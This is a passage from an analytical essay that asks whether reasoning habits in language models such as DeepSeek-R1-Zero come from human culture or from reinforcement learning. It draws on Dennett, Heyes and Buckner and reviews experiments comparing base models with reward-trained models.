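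He then argues that all genuine learning must work by generating and testing. Learning gives a system a new design, and the information in that design has to come from somewhere. If it all comes from outside, as when a programmer rewrites a program, then the programmer did the designing and the program learned nothing. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, then the real design work happened earlier. In the only remaining case, the old design leaves the outcome open and something undesigned, such as a random variation or a chance event, helps to settle it. To do better than luck, the system needs both a generator of such contributions and a tester that rejects bad ones using information the system already has.

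Dennett calls this argument sketchy, and it probably proves less than he wanted. In pretraining, the training program calculates from each error which way to adjust every weight, rather than trying random changes and discarding the bad ones. Humean creatures are also a problem for his argument, since they learn without trying anything. A defender could broaden "generate-and-test" to cover these cases, but then it would be hard to say what the term excludes. The third account doesn't need the universal claim, only the weaker one that people ordinarily learn from others partly by trial and error, and the evidence for that is good.

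### Practice, marks and the pupil's arithmetic

A pupil learning long division gets the digits, the layout and the order of the steps from a teacher. The pupil then does exercises, gets many wrong, sees the marks and tries again, and after a few weeks reliably gets the right answers. Most of the improvement happens during practice, and the teacher could not have supplied it directly. We still consider the pupil's arithmetic cultural. Dennett (1998), in *Memes*, gives arithmetic and writing as examples of memes that people carefully teach to each new generation.

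In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers a theory of such cases. She separates three sources of information in a developing mind: nature is what a child inherits through genes, nurture is what it gets from its own dealings with its surroundings, and culture is what it inherits through social interaction. She argues that culture supplies ways of thinking (the "mills" of the mind) as well as things to think about (the "grist"), and she calls the culturally inherited mills cognitive gadgets. Her clearest example is reading. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes to have evolved specially for it, yet literate people have brain mechanisms dedicated to reading, which they acquired through demonstrations, instructions, feedback and encouragement. She says some gadgets spread while others died out because the holders of the successful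 ones had "more students, not just more babies".

Feedback is on her list, so learning by feedback cannot disqualify a skill from being cultural. If it did, reading would fail the test.

Children's talk to themselves is another case in which instruction and practice are hard to separate. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought this talk was immature conversation, which children gave up as they learned to take account of a listener. Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner illustrates Vygotsky's view with the rhymes many cultures have for tying shoes, with rabbit ears for the loops. The child works at the laces by trial and error, while a rhyme that somebody else composed keeps the steps in order. Experimental evidence supports the idea that inner speech continues to help adults in this way. When adults have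 to keep repeating sentences, they get worse at finding their bearings in tasks that combine the shape of a space with other cues.

Nativists, who think that much of the human mind is inborn, object that Heyes gives genes too small a part. They cite evidence that abilities such as imitation are partly heritable, and they raise the possibility of genetic accommodation, in which a learned skill matters for so long that natural selection favours people who pick it up easily, until some of it is inborn. Heyes grants that children start with an extensive genetic kit, including a friendly temperament, an interest in faces and voices, and strong general powers of learning. She wants researchers to check, skill by skill, whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to explain the skill the child ends up with. If not, genes must have supplied the rest. In *Testing cognitive gadgets*,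 she replies that embracing genetic accommodation would leave research on the origins of human thinking without empirical constraints. Her complaint about method is fair, but it gives no reason to think that accommodation didn't happen.

Dennett took a middle position. He held that words enter a brain that already has some structure, and cited evidence that young children have an inborn head start with concepts such as ownership. The dispute matters much less for language models, because a network normally begins pretraining with random weights. Its developers choose its architecture but do not build in methods for tasks such as solving equations, so it learns those methods from text or from practice.

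R1-Zero's training was fairly similar to a pupil's education. Pretraining gave it the words and the worked solutions, and its developers set the exercises and decided how to mark them. Practice made up a small share of the text it learned from. Even if its 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens each, which is probably an overestimate, they would total less than 0.4% of the pretraining text. That share is weak evidence of how much practice mattered, though, because a few weeks of exercises can change how a pupil uses years of schooling.

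Even a habit that nobody wanted can be a by-product of a human standard. Dennett regards deliberate breeding, which gave the dachshund its short legs, as a special case of natural selection in which people supply most of the selective pressure. In a text published by Edge, he mentions suppliers who bred laboratory mice to mature early and got short-lived mice as a side effect. A reward for right answers might likewise have favoured mixed languages in R1-Zero's traces.

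So the use of reinforcement learning is not in itself evidence that a habit is uncultural, but not everything learned through practice is cultural either. A pupil doing exercises may find a shortcut that no teacher knows. The pupil used methods learned from others to find it, but the shortcut itself is private until the pupil shows it to someone.

### Language models as inner speech

Buckner proposes treating a language model as something like a person's inner speech, one component that coordinates others, rather than as a whole mind. He takes this partly from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who suggested in 1988 that a parallel network could run a slow, serial rule-follower as a virtual machine, with sentences from public culture as its program. Dennett published a similar account in 1991.

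One of Buckner's examples fits Dennett's account especially well. A version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic problems. When researchers added a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, it solved up to 78.7%. Buckner, who has taught introductory logic for twenty years, says reminders like this also make a dramatic difference to his students. In both cases a short sentence sets up a procedure for the task, much as the psychologist's instructions did for Dennett's volunteer with the two buttons.

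Buckner wrote that pure language models lack lasting memories, stable goals and much else that a human thinker has. Developers have since added versions of some of these, and a reasoning trace can play the part of inner speech even without them. Two other differences weaken the comparison more. A child's private speech turns into muttering and then into silence as the child gets better at a task, whereas R1-Zero's traces grew longer. The words in a trace also may not always help the model through their meaning. Buckner describes an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, who trained models to write rows of meaningless dots before answering. With the dots, the models reached 94% to 100% accuracy on two artificial tasks that they could not solve without them, apparently because the extra tokens gave the network room for more calculation.

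### Habits that nobody else has to learn

The comparison with a pupil is weakest on whether other people must be able to use the habit. A teacher usually reads the working as well as the answer, and will object to a private notation even when the answer is right. Later the pupil may have to explain the method to a classmate or a child. If a way of doing division works well for one person but nobody else can follow it, it will disappear when that person stops using it. The methods that survive in a culture are therefore ones that a great many people, each with limited memory and patience, have been able to learn from someone else.

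No person had to understand R1-Zero's reasoning traces. The program that graded them checked only the answer and the format, so the reasoning had to be useful only to the network that wrote it.

In his speculations about the origin of music, Dennett imagines a hominid who sits on a log and bangs it with a stick for no good reason, finds the sound slightly more rewarding than silence, and keeps doing it. As long as the drummer is alone, Dennett says, he has "simply developed a habit". The drumming becomes a piece of culture, or meme, only when others hear it and start drumming too, and this can happen even if it is useless to everyone. By this standard, a quirk that reinforcement learning produces in one model's traces is a habit, but it could become a meme when developers train other models on those traces.

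R1-Zero learned to read from human text, so early in reinforcement learning it would probably have had trouble using a trace that strayed far from human writing. This would have kept its traces close to ordinary language. But reinforcement learning changes how the network reads as well as how it writes. Over a long run, it could learn to use phrases that would puzzle anyone else, and a reward for correct answers does not discourage them. A person's private shorthand can also become hard for others to understand, but people have to write to each other too, which helps keep their language understandable.

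### Whether culture is copied at all

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raises a different objection, which concerns human culture as much as models. He argues that people mostly reconstruct culture rather than copy it from one another. A learner sees only the outward results of what somebody else knows and has to work out what produced them. Someone who retells a folk tale remembers the gist and rebuilds the rest from a general knowledge of wolves, grandmothers and how stories go. Two tellers may then produce similar versions because they have similar minds. Sperber calls this copying only if the later version gets its resemblance from the earlier one, which he thinks is the exception. Heyes similarly considers "copying" a risky word for cultural inheritance, because nobody sends a cognitive mechanism through the air as "a pellet of information".

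Dennett answered that accurate copying often works by reconstruction. A child who hears a word in an unfamiliar accent repeats it in their own accent, and it is still the same word, because speakers correct what they hear to fit a small set of standard sounds. Other critics objected that ideas, unlike genes, jump freely between lineages. Dennett replied that bacterial genes do this too, and that memes don't have to behave like the genes of large animals.

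The answer is convincing for words, numerals and the layout of long division, because each has a standard form that learners can be corrected towards. It is less convincing for a looser habit, such as noticing that a result looks too big, which has no standard form. Each learner probably rebuilds that habit from hints and experience.

Sperber's description fits pretraining fairly well. The network receives the written results of human thinking and has to develop a process that produces similar text. That process may differ from the one in the writers' heads. Reinforcement learning then corrects the network towards the right answer, whatever method it uses to get there. A model may therefore come to check its sums as people do without having copied the habit, just as AlphaGo Zero arrived at some corner sequences that human players use.

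### Four meanings of "culturally installed"

Much of the disagreement so far comes from conflating four claims about a habit. The claim about materials is that the habit's words and elementary methods came from other people. The claim about the standard is that other people set the problems and decided what counted as success. The claim about copying, which is stronger, is that the learner took the habit itself from another mind. The claim about the medium is that the habit is carried out in a public language.

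In human schooling the four usually go together, so there is seldom any need to distinguish them. They come apart in less ordinary cases.

| Habit | Materials from others | Standard set by others | Copied from another mind | Runs in a public language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil's long division | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shortcut the pupil finds alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brother John's use of a tape recorder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not during a seizure |
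| AlphaGo Zero's opening moves | No | Yes | No | No |
| The lone drummer's drumming | No | No | No | No |
| R1-Zero's checking of its work | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Mostly |

Brother John was a French Canadian monk whose epileptic seizures left him conscious but unable to produce or understand words, even silently. He could still work a tape recorder during a seizure, which some people take as evidence of how much thought is possible without language. Dennett replies that Brother John had learned such skills earlier with the help of language. He compares such thinking to barefoot waterskiing, which is possible only briefly and after a start on skis. If Dennett is right, a habit learned through culture can later work without words.

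Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, contrasts Vygotsky's view that people think in a natural language they have internalised with Jerry Fodor's view that they think in a separate code, which they need before they can learn any language. A language model's trace is in a public language in Vygotsky's sense, but the calculations that choose each token are not in any language that people speak, even in the base model. Researchers can therefore compare traces from before and after reinforcement learning to see whether they have moved away from human language, but that question doesn't apply to the calculations.

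The most sensible definition is that a habit is culturally installed if the learner got the method largely from other people, even if it took a lot of practice to get it working. A shared standard is not enough, or AlphaGo Zero's moves would be cultural because people invented Go, and the dachshund's legs would be cultural because people liked them short. Shared materials are not enough either, or every new idea expressed in English would count as inherited. Requiring exact copying would be too strict, because it would rule out much of what children learn at school.

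On that reading, R1-Zero clearly qualifies in its materials and its standard, but whether it qualifies in its methods is an open question. Heyes suggests approaching the same question in children by looking at what a skill varies with. Variation with a child's surroundings points to nurture, while variation with things the child could only have got by cultural learning points to culture. Researchers can test this more cleanly in language models than in children. They can take two base models that learned from different text, give them the same problems and the same reward, and see whether both start checking their work. They can also sample from a base model before reinforcement learning begins and count how often it already checks its work.

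## Were the reasoning habits already in the pretrained model?

A reasoning model easily beats the base model it came from when each gets a single try. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave both kinds of model many tries. They tested three base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions that other researchers had trained with a reward for correct answers. Each model got between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem, with no worked examples in the prompt.

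The reward-trained models scored higher when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small. But the base models' scores rose faster as k grew, and overtook the reward-trained models' scores somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

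More training made this worse. When Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 450 steps in their own run, its single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On new problems of the same kind, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Filtering alone could not have caused pass@256 to fall on either set.

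Yue and colleagues' claim that base models end up ahead on every benchmark is slightly too strong. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, all six of the reinforcement learning algorithms they tried scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), a lead of at most six problems.

The base model's successful attempts also look like reasoning. On an AIME problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, the 7-billion-parameter base model first got −88/3 and wrote that the number of residents cannot be negative, so there must be an error. It started again, rejected a second attempt that led to 900 = 1,924, and got the correct answer, 73, on its third approach. Yue and colleagues picked this trace out of 2,048 attempts, so it is not typical, but the model checked its work and backtracked twice without any reinforcement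 learning.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 grade-school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the base model, it solved all 29.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the base model already solved those problems in an average of 23.5% of sampled attempts, even though its most likely attempt was wrong. For problems like these, reinforcement learning clearly made an existing ability more reliable. They provide little evidence about problems that the base model solves once in ten thousand tries.

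Part of the measured gain from a short training run comes from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. Du and colleagues graded every answer twice in their main experiment, which used a small Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions. The strict score, which required the answer to be in the right tags, rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The lenient score, which accepted a correct answer in any form, rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one case, the model worked out before the training run that the answer was 7 but lost the point because it left out the tag.

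Worked examples in the prompt can have much the same effect. In another of their comparisons, a few examples raised a base model's score on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, which is harder, examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. This suggests that harder problems need something a few examples don't supply.

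### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two similarly sized base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the same problems with the same reward. The two models had learned from different text beforehand. The problems came from Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

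Both models began with similar, low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers suddenly became longer and more accurate. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama solved about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the reason in four habits of skilled human problem-solvers. Verification means checking a result, and backtracking means dropping an approach that isn't working. Setting subgoals means breaking the problem into smaller ones, and working backwards means starting from the target, for instance by asking which numbers divide 75. The team used another language model to count these habits in the two models' answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. A Llama with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked.

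Llama may therefore have shown these habits too rarely for the reward to reinforce them. To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen. With examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, its score stayed at 30% to 35%, so the improvement did not come from writing longer solutions.

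Surprisingly, Llama learned just as much from examples whose answers were all wrong as from correct solutions, provided the examples displayed the habits. It apparently learned how to approach a problem from the examples, then learned to get the answers right by practicing with the reward.

When the model had learned all four habits from examples, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two. Which habits it strengthens probably depends on the game. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tracked similar habits in other base models, but replaced working backwards, which was not relevant to its problems, with listing possible cases.

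Qwen also changed how it checked its work. Earlier in training, it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without writing out whether each one worked. So the contrast between children's private speech, which fades, and R1-Zero's traces, which kept getting longer, may not hold for every model.

### The "aha moment"

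Guo and colleagues attributed R1-Zero's sudden use of "wait", and the second thoughts that followed it, to reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from, on 500 competition-style questions. They also tested several Qwen, Llama and smaller DeepSeek models. None of the models tested had been through reinforcement learning. They counted an answer as reflective only if it contained a phrase from a short list, such as "double-check" or "think again", and another language model also classified the answer as reconsidering earlier work.

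Nearly all the base models reflected on some questions. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, wrote "Aha!" in one answer before trying a trigonometric identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "awkward silence" between asterisks, as people do in online chat to describe an action, and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

R1-Zero's base model already reconsidered its reasoning at times, but reinforcement learning made this much more frequent. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reasonably concludes that reflection alone cannot define an "aha moment", since it can appear before reinforcement learning starts. The paper also mentions a replication in which the model learned to correct itself in complex ways without ever using the chatty tone of DeepSeek's example.

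It is also unclear how much the reflection helps. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with reflection to those without it. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Reflection may still help, because a model may reflect most when an attempt is already going badly. It may also have helped during training by leading the model to try other approaches.

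Liu and colleagues also found an explanation for some of the growth in R1-Zero's traces in DeepSeek's algorithm, which divides each attempt's contribution to training by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens is therefore penalized only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 800, which trains the model to make its wrong answers longer. When the team removed this division and made another adjustment, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. Longer traces alone are therefore poor evidence that R1-Zero was thinking more carefully.

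### Knowing how and knowing when

Base models can check their work and backtrack, yet they do much worse than reasoning models. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that base models already have the reasoning skills and that reasoning models learn when to use them. They tested this by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model.

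They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 types, based on the model's internal activity. The types correspond roughly to steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity. Finally, they had the base model write the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

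Four of their reasoning models had been trained only by reinforcement learning. For these, steering the base model on only about 5% to 12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap on three sets of mathematics problems. The largest pair, at 32 billion parameters, did especially well on grade-school problems, where the base model scored 69.5% alone and 95.5% with steering, against 97.2% for the reasoning model. The timing of each type of step mattered a good deal, since the steered models they tested closed only 20% to 28% of the gap when the team chose the type at random.

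For four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, the same method closed only 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation gives a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use the ones it has. They acknowledge that the low figure could also mean their vectors were not good enough. The 76% is also uncertain, because the team fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's choice of tokens, which may have passed some of what that model had learned to the base model, although a handful of vectors can't store many solutions.

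Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, intervened more directly and on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, and its single-try accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3% on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then had the base model write solutions, comparing the two models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. Where these differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the RL-trained model's token.

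That recovered 90.5% of the gain. The table compares this with other changes to the way the base model wrote.

| Change to the base model's writing | Solved on a single try |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| First word always "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own favourite token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% |
| The reward-trained model's favourite token wherever the two models differ | 18.4% |
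| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| The reward-trained model, for comparison | 19.3% |

The reward-trained model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain. A single word can't teach a model to solve competition problems, so "Alright" presumably led the base model to continue with a kind of text it already knew, in which someone works patiently through a problem, much as "Let's think step by step" did for GPT-3.

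When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by rule, it had the opposite effect and cut accuracy by more than half, even though the reward-trained model used the word 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times. Under another rule, which inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. In a successful solution, the word came just after a total and introduced the question of whether anything had been counted twice.

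These results support the view that timing matters, but they don't fully confirm Venhoff and colleagues' account. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 of the replacements in successful solutions to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% were ordinary changes of wording and only 2.6% involved opening or pausing words, so most are hard to describe as decisions to check or backtrack. Zhang and colleagues describe a direct test, which they have not run. It would keep only the reflective replacements, in the places the reward-trained model selected, and compare them with a rule that inserts the same number.

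They also tried to get the gain without using the trained model, by making the base model favour its own likeliest solutions more strongly. This helped a little on MATH-500 but brought no consistent improvement on AIME. That result is consistent with the selection account, because a reward favours correct solutions, and on hard problems the likeliest solutions are often wrong.

The 4% figure also weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that the reward-trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical attempts, and took this as evidence that the base model could already write those solutions. But they measured predictability with perplexity, which averages over all tokens. If the base model gives 96% of a solution's tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other 4% a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is about 1.25, where 1 would mean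 perfectly predictable. Yet a solution of 6,000 tokens would include 240 tokens that the base model produces only one time in twenty. The base model could therefore write any one sentence of the solution but would be very unlikely ever to write the whole solution.

Du and colleagues found something similar inside the network. They identified internal features that a small model needs for arithmetic, and removing them cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Switching the same features on in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added. The base model already had the features, but their activity faded as it wrote, while they stayed active in the model trained with reinforcement learning. This is consistent with reinforcement learning having taught the model to keep using methods it already had.

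### How human the traces look

If the habits came from human text, the traces should resemble human reasoning in more than vocabulary. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) studied the traces of R1, the finished model. R1's traces are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than R1-Zero's would be, because R1 also learned by imitation.

R1's traces follow a regular order. The model restates the problem's goal, breaks the problem into parts, works towards a first answer, and then goes over the problem again, often several times, as a careful student might. But it often returns to a version of the problem that it has already examined, and its repeated checks may differ little from one another. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination. Each problem has a trace length that works best, and accuracy falls beyond it. R1 also can't reliably keep to a length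 limit set in the prompt.

People take longer to understand sentences that mislead them at first, such as "The old man the boat", and R1 similarly writes longer traces about them. But it can also write long, looping traces about the simple sentences the researchers included for comparison, which no fluent reader would find difficult. When asked to draw an object with keyboard characters, R1 relies heavily on symbols and calculation, and it doesn't improve its drawing from draft to draft as a person would.

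R1 also explores differently from people. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) describes a task in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human scores, but it spent more of its attempts than people did on new combinations that failed.

R1's traces show the influence of particular human cultures. On moral and cultural questions, it reasons for longer in English than in Chinese and expresses different values in the two languages. Marjanović and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while OpenAI's gpt-oss reasons very differently. If rewards for correct answers pushed every model towards one best way of thinking, we would expect the models to reason more alike.

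### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts an answer as correct even if the working is nonsense. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Over 1,024 guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. A model that could narrow the answer to 100 possibilities without solving the problem would have about a 92% chance of guessing it at least once in 256 tries.

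Both models benefit from guessing, but the base model probably benefits more because its answers vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 attempts by the base model produced 9.4 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the reward-trained model. Some of the base models' catch-up at large k may therefore be luck.

Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. They removed the AIME questions that the base model occasionally got right when it answered without working, which left 18 of the 30. Of the hardest remaining questions that the base model solved, they could clearly judge six, and the model had produced at least one valid solution to five of them. The reward-trained model had valid solutions to four of its six. On grade-school problems, the base model had valid solutions to 24 of the 25 hardest it had solved.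 The successes are therefore not mostly luck, but for competition mathematics that conclusion depends on a handful of problems.

The trace about the 900 residents shows how hard it is to judge such solutions. The four ownership figures add up to 2,024, but the model writes 1,924. It then writes 805 for 437 + 2 × 234, which equals 905. The method is sound, and the final answer is right because the two errors, each 100 too low, cancel out.

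Programming problems are a better safeguard against guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there, with the models that had not had reinforcement learning catching up as k grew. But their coding experiments started from fine-tuned models rather than base models. One had already learned to follow instructions, and another had imitated DeepSeek-R1. These results therefore show what reinforcement learning adds to a fine-tuned model, not what pretraining alone supplied.

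### Small models and short runs

Most of these experiments are far smaller than R1-Zero's training. Yue and colleagues' own 450-step run used a model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1-Zero's size, and about 460,000 attempts, fewer than a tenth as many. Gandhi and colleagues' models had 3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' main model had 4 billion.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment also produced smaller gains. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled their model's AIME score, to 19.3%, whereas R1-Zero's score on the 2024 exam rose about fivefold. With 256 tries per problem (k = 256), their base model matched the reward-trained model, and each solved about 61% of the problems. We can infer little from this about whether DeepSeek-V3-Base could match R1-Zero in 256 tries or many more.

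The result also seems to depend on how the training is done. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better at large k, though the base model still overtook it. They leave open whether much more training would change the outcome, and some researchers who trained for longer report that it does. Du and colleagues continued one run for another 2,000 steps, and the lenient score, which ignores formatting, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model had learned the formatting first and improved its reasoning more slowly, so a short run would have missed most of the improvement in reasoning.

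Liu and colleagues found reflection in the base model that R1-Zero was trained from, so we can be fairly confident that R1-Zero's habit of reconsidering its work existed before its reinforcement learning began. It is much less certain that the base model could have solved the same problems as R1-Zero.

### Where the base models got the habits

A habit that was present before reinforcement learning may not have come from people. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web pages and found that few contained verification or backtracking. That fits Guo and colleagues' worry that people leave their checking out of written solutions. Ordinary mathematical pages therefore don't look like a rich source of Qwen's habits.

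Qwen's developers may have trained the reasoning habits into the base model on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen's mathematical base models did best when given a question with no template around it. On five sets of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% that way, compared with 23.8% when four worked examples came before the question. A model trained only to continue text shouldn't behave like this, so the team suspects that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. Other models may have written some of those answers, in which case Qwen would have learned its habits from people only indirectly, if at all.

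DeepSeek-V3-Base provides better evidence. Without a template, it was the least likely of the tested models to answer a question rather than continue the text, so Liu and colleagues describe it as a nearly pure base model. Its phrase "awkward silence" also looks much more like something from an internet conversation than like a developer's idea of a model solution. Phrasing also differed between model families. Qwen models often wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which the DeepSeek models never used, while Llama models more often wrote "think again". Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in the training text. Heyes would look for this sort of variation when deciding whether a child got a skill from other people.

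Gandhi and colleagues came closest to tracing the habits to a human source. They selected one set of web pages on mathematics that contained the four habits and another that contained almost none. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as a question, some thinking and an answer, keeping the habits where the original had them. The team then further pretrained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other, before reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on the first set, but improved only a little after training on the second. The rewriting model may have exaggerated the habits it found. But it rewrote both sets, so the difference must have come from the original pages, and people presumably wrote most of those, since the collection dates from 2023. Pages that show these habits are rare, but a few million tokens of rewritten ones were enough for reinforcement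 learning to build on.

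## Can reinforcement learning build procedures that pretraining did not supply?

Gandhi and colleagues could trace a habit to particular web pages because they had chosen the pages. Outside researchers can't do this for most of the text a commercial model was trained on. If Qwen uses an unfamiliar method after reinforcement learning, the method may have come from reinforcement learning, or it may have already been in the pretraining text. Sampling the base model can't show which is true, because a method that never appears in the samples may just be very rare.

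Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a small world with known rules and training a model only on text they generate from it. They then know exactly which steps the model saw before reinforcement learning.

### A rewriting game

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built such a world out of strings of letters. It has a 20-letter alphabet and a list of rules that each replace one letter with a particular string of two to six letters. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. This is called expansion. The rules also work backwards, so iq can turn back into s, which is called contraction.

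The team first trained a small network from scratch on long chains of moves, with one move per line, each applying exactly one rule. A program picked every move at random from the legal ones, so the chains had no goal.

Next, during reinforcement learning, the model received a word that a program had made by expanding a single letter several times, and had to shrink it back to that letter, line by line. The model earned a reward of 1 if it ended with the right letter and each line started from the word the previous line produced, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether each line followed the rules.

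The model could write only 256 tokens, which was enough to apply the rules one at a time on the easiest problems. The other problems needed one to four more steps than would fit.

A model can get round such a limit. Suppose, for example, that it has to turn ndiq into a and has room for only two lines.

| Method | What the model writes | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| One rule per line | ndiq → qiq → qs → a | 3 |
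| Two separate contractions in one line | ndiq → qs → a | 2 |
| Two successive contractions in one line | ndiq → qiq → a | 2 |

The step from qiq to a merges two successive contractions, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. Pretraining contained both rules, iq to s and qs to a, but no line that went straight from qiq to a. The step from ndiq to qs changes two separate parts of the word at once, which they call a parallel contraction. Because the team knows every rule, it can spot lines that no combination of rules justifies, such as one that turns ndi into a.

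### What the reward added

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved three of the 16 test problems that were one step too long and one of the 16 that were two steps too long. It solved none of the 32 longer problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems from even the longest group within 16 attempts, although that training included only problems up to two steps too long.

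This comparison makes reinforcement learning look somewhat better than it should. The pretrained model had seen only random moves, and it solved just ten of the 16 problems that did fit the limit. A stricter comparison is with rejection fine-tuning, where the model attempts the same problems and then learns to imitate its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning raised scores faster at first but soon stopped helping. Reinforcement learning started more slowly, kept improving, and ended with its largest lead on the hardest problems.

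Early in reinforcement learning, the successful solutions mostly applied one rule at a time. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and were more common than ordinary ones by about step 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later. By the end, the model was mostly reusing macros from earlier in training, so it had built up a stock of shortcuts rather than just finding a new one by chance each time.

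The model trained by imitation tried plenty of shortcuts too, but most of them were invalid. A successful attempt can contain an invalid line, and a model that imitates the attempt learns that line too. Reinforcement learning also trains on failed attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, with an advantage of +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the same invalid shortcut appears in one correct attempt and four wrong ones, its total is 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.6, so training makes it less likely.

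Abdulsalam and colleagues give the general formula. If n of G attempts are correct, and a shortcut appears in k⁺ of the correct attempts and k⁻ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{total advantage} = \sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The total is positive only if the shortcut appears in a larger share of correct attempts than of wrong ones. The formula omits some details of the algorithm, including the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, but it shows why failures are useful. Some invalid lines still survived, and because the reward did not depend on the rules, a few of the model's successes may have contained invalid lines.

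### What pretraining had to contain

The shortcuts appeared after only some kinds of pretraining. The team varied the weight given to contractions relative to expansions in the random chains. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, a weight of 1 gave the contraction a one-in-four chance, and a weight of 4 gave it a four-in-seven chance. A higher weight produced more contractions and longer runs of consecutive contractions.

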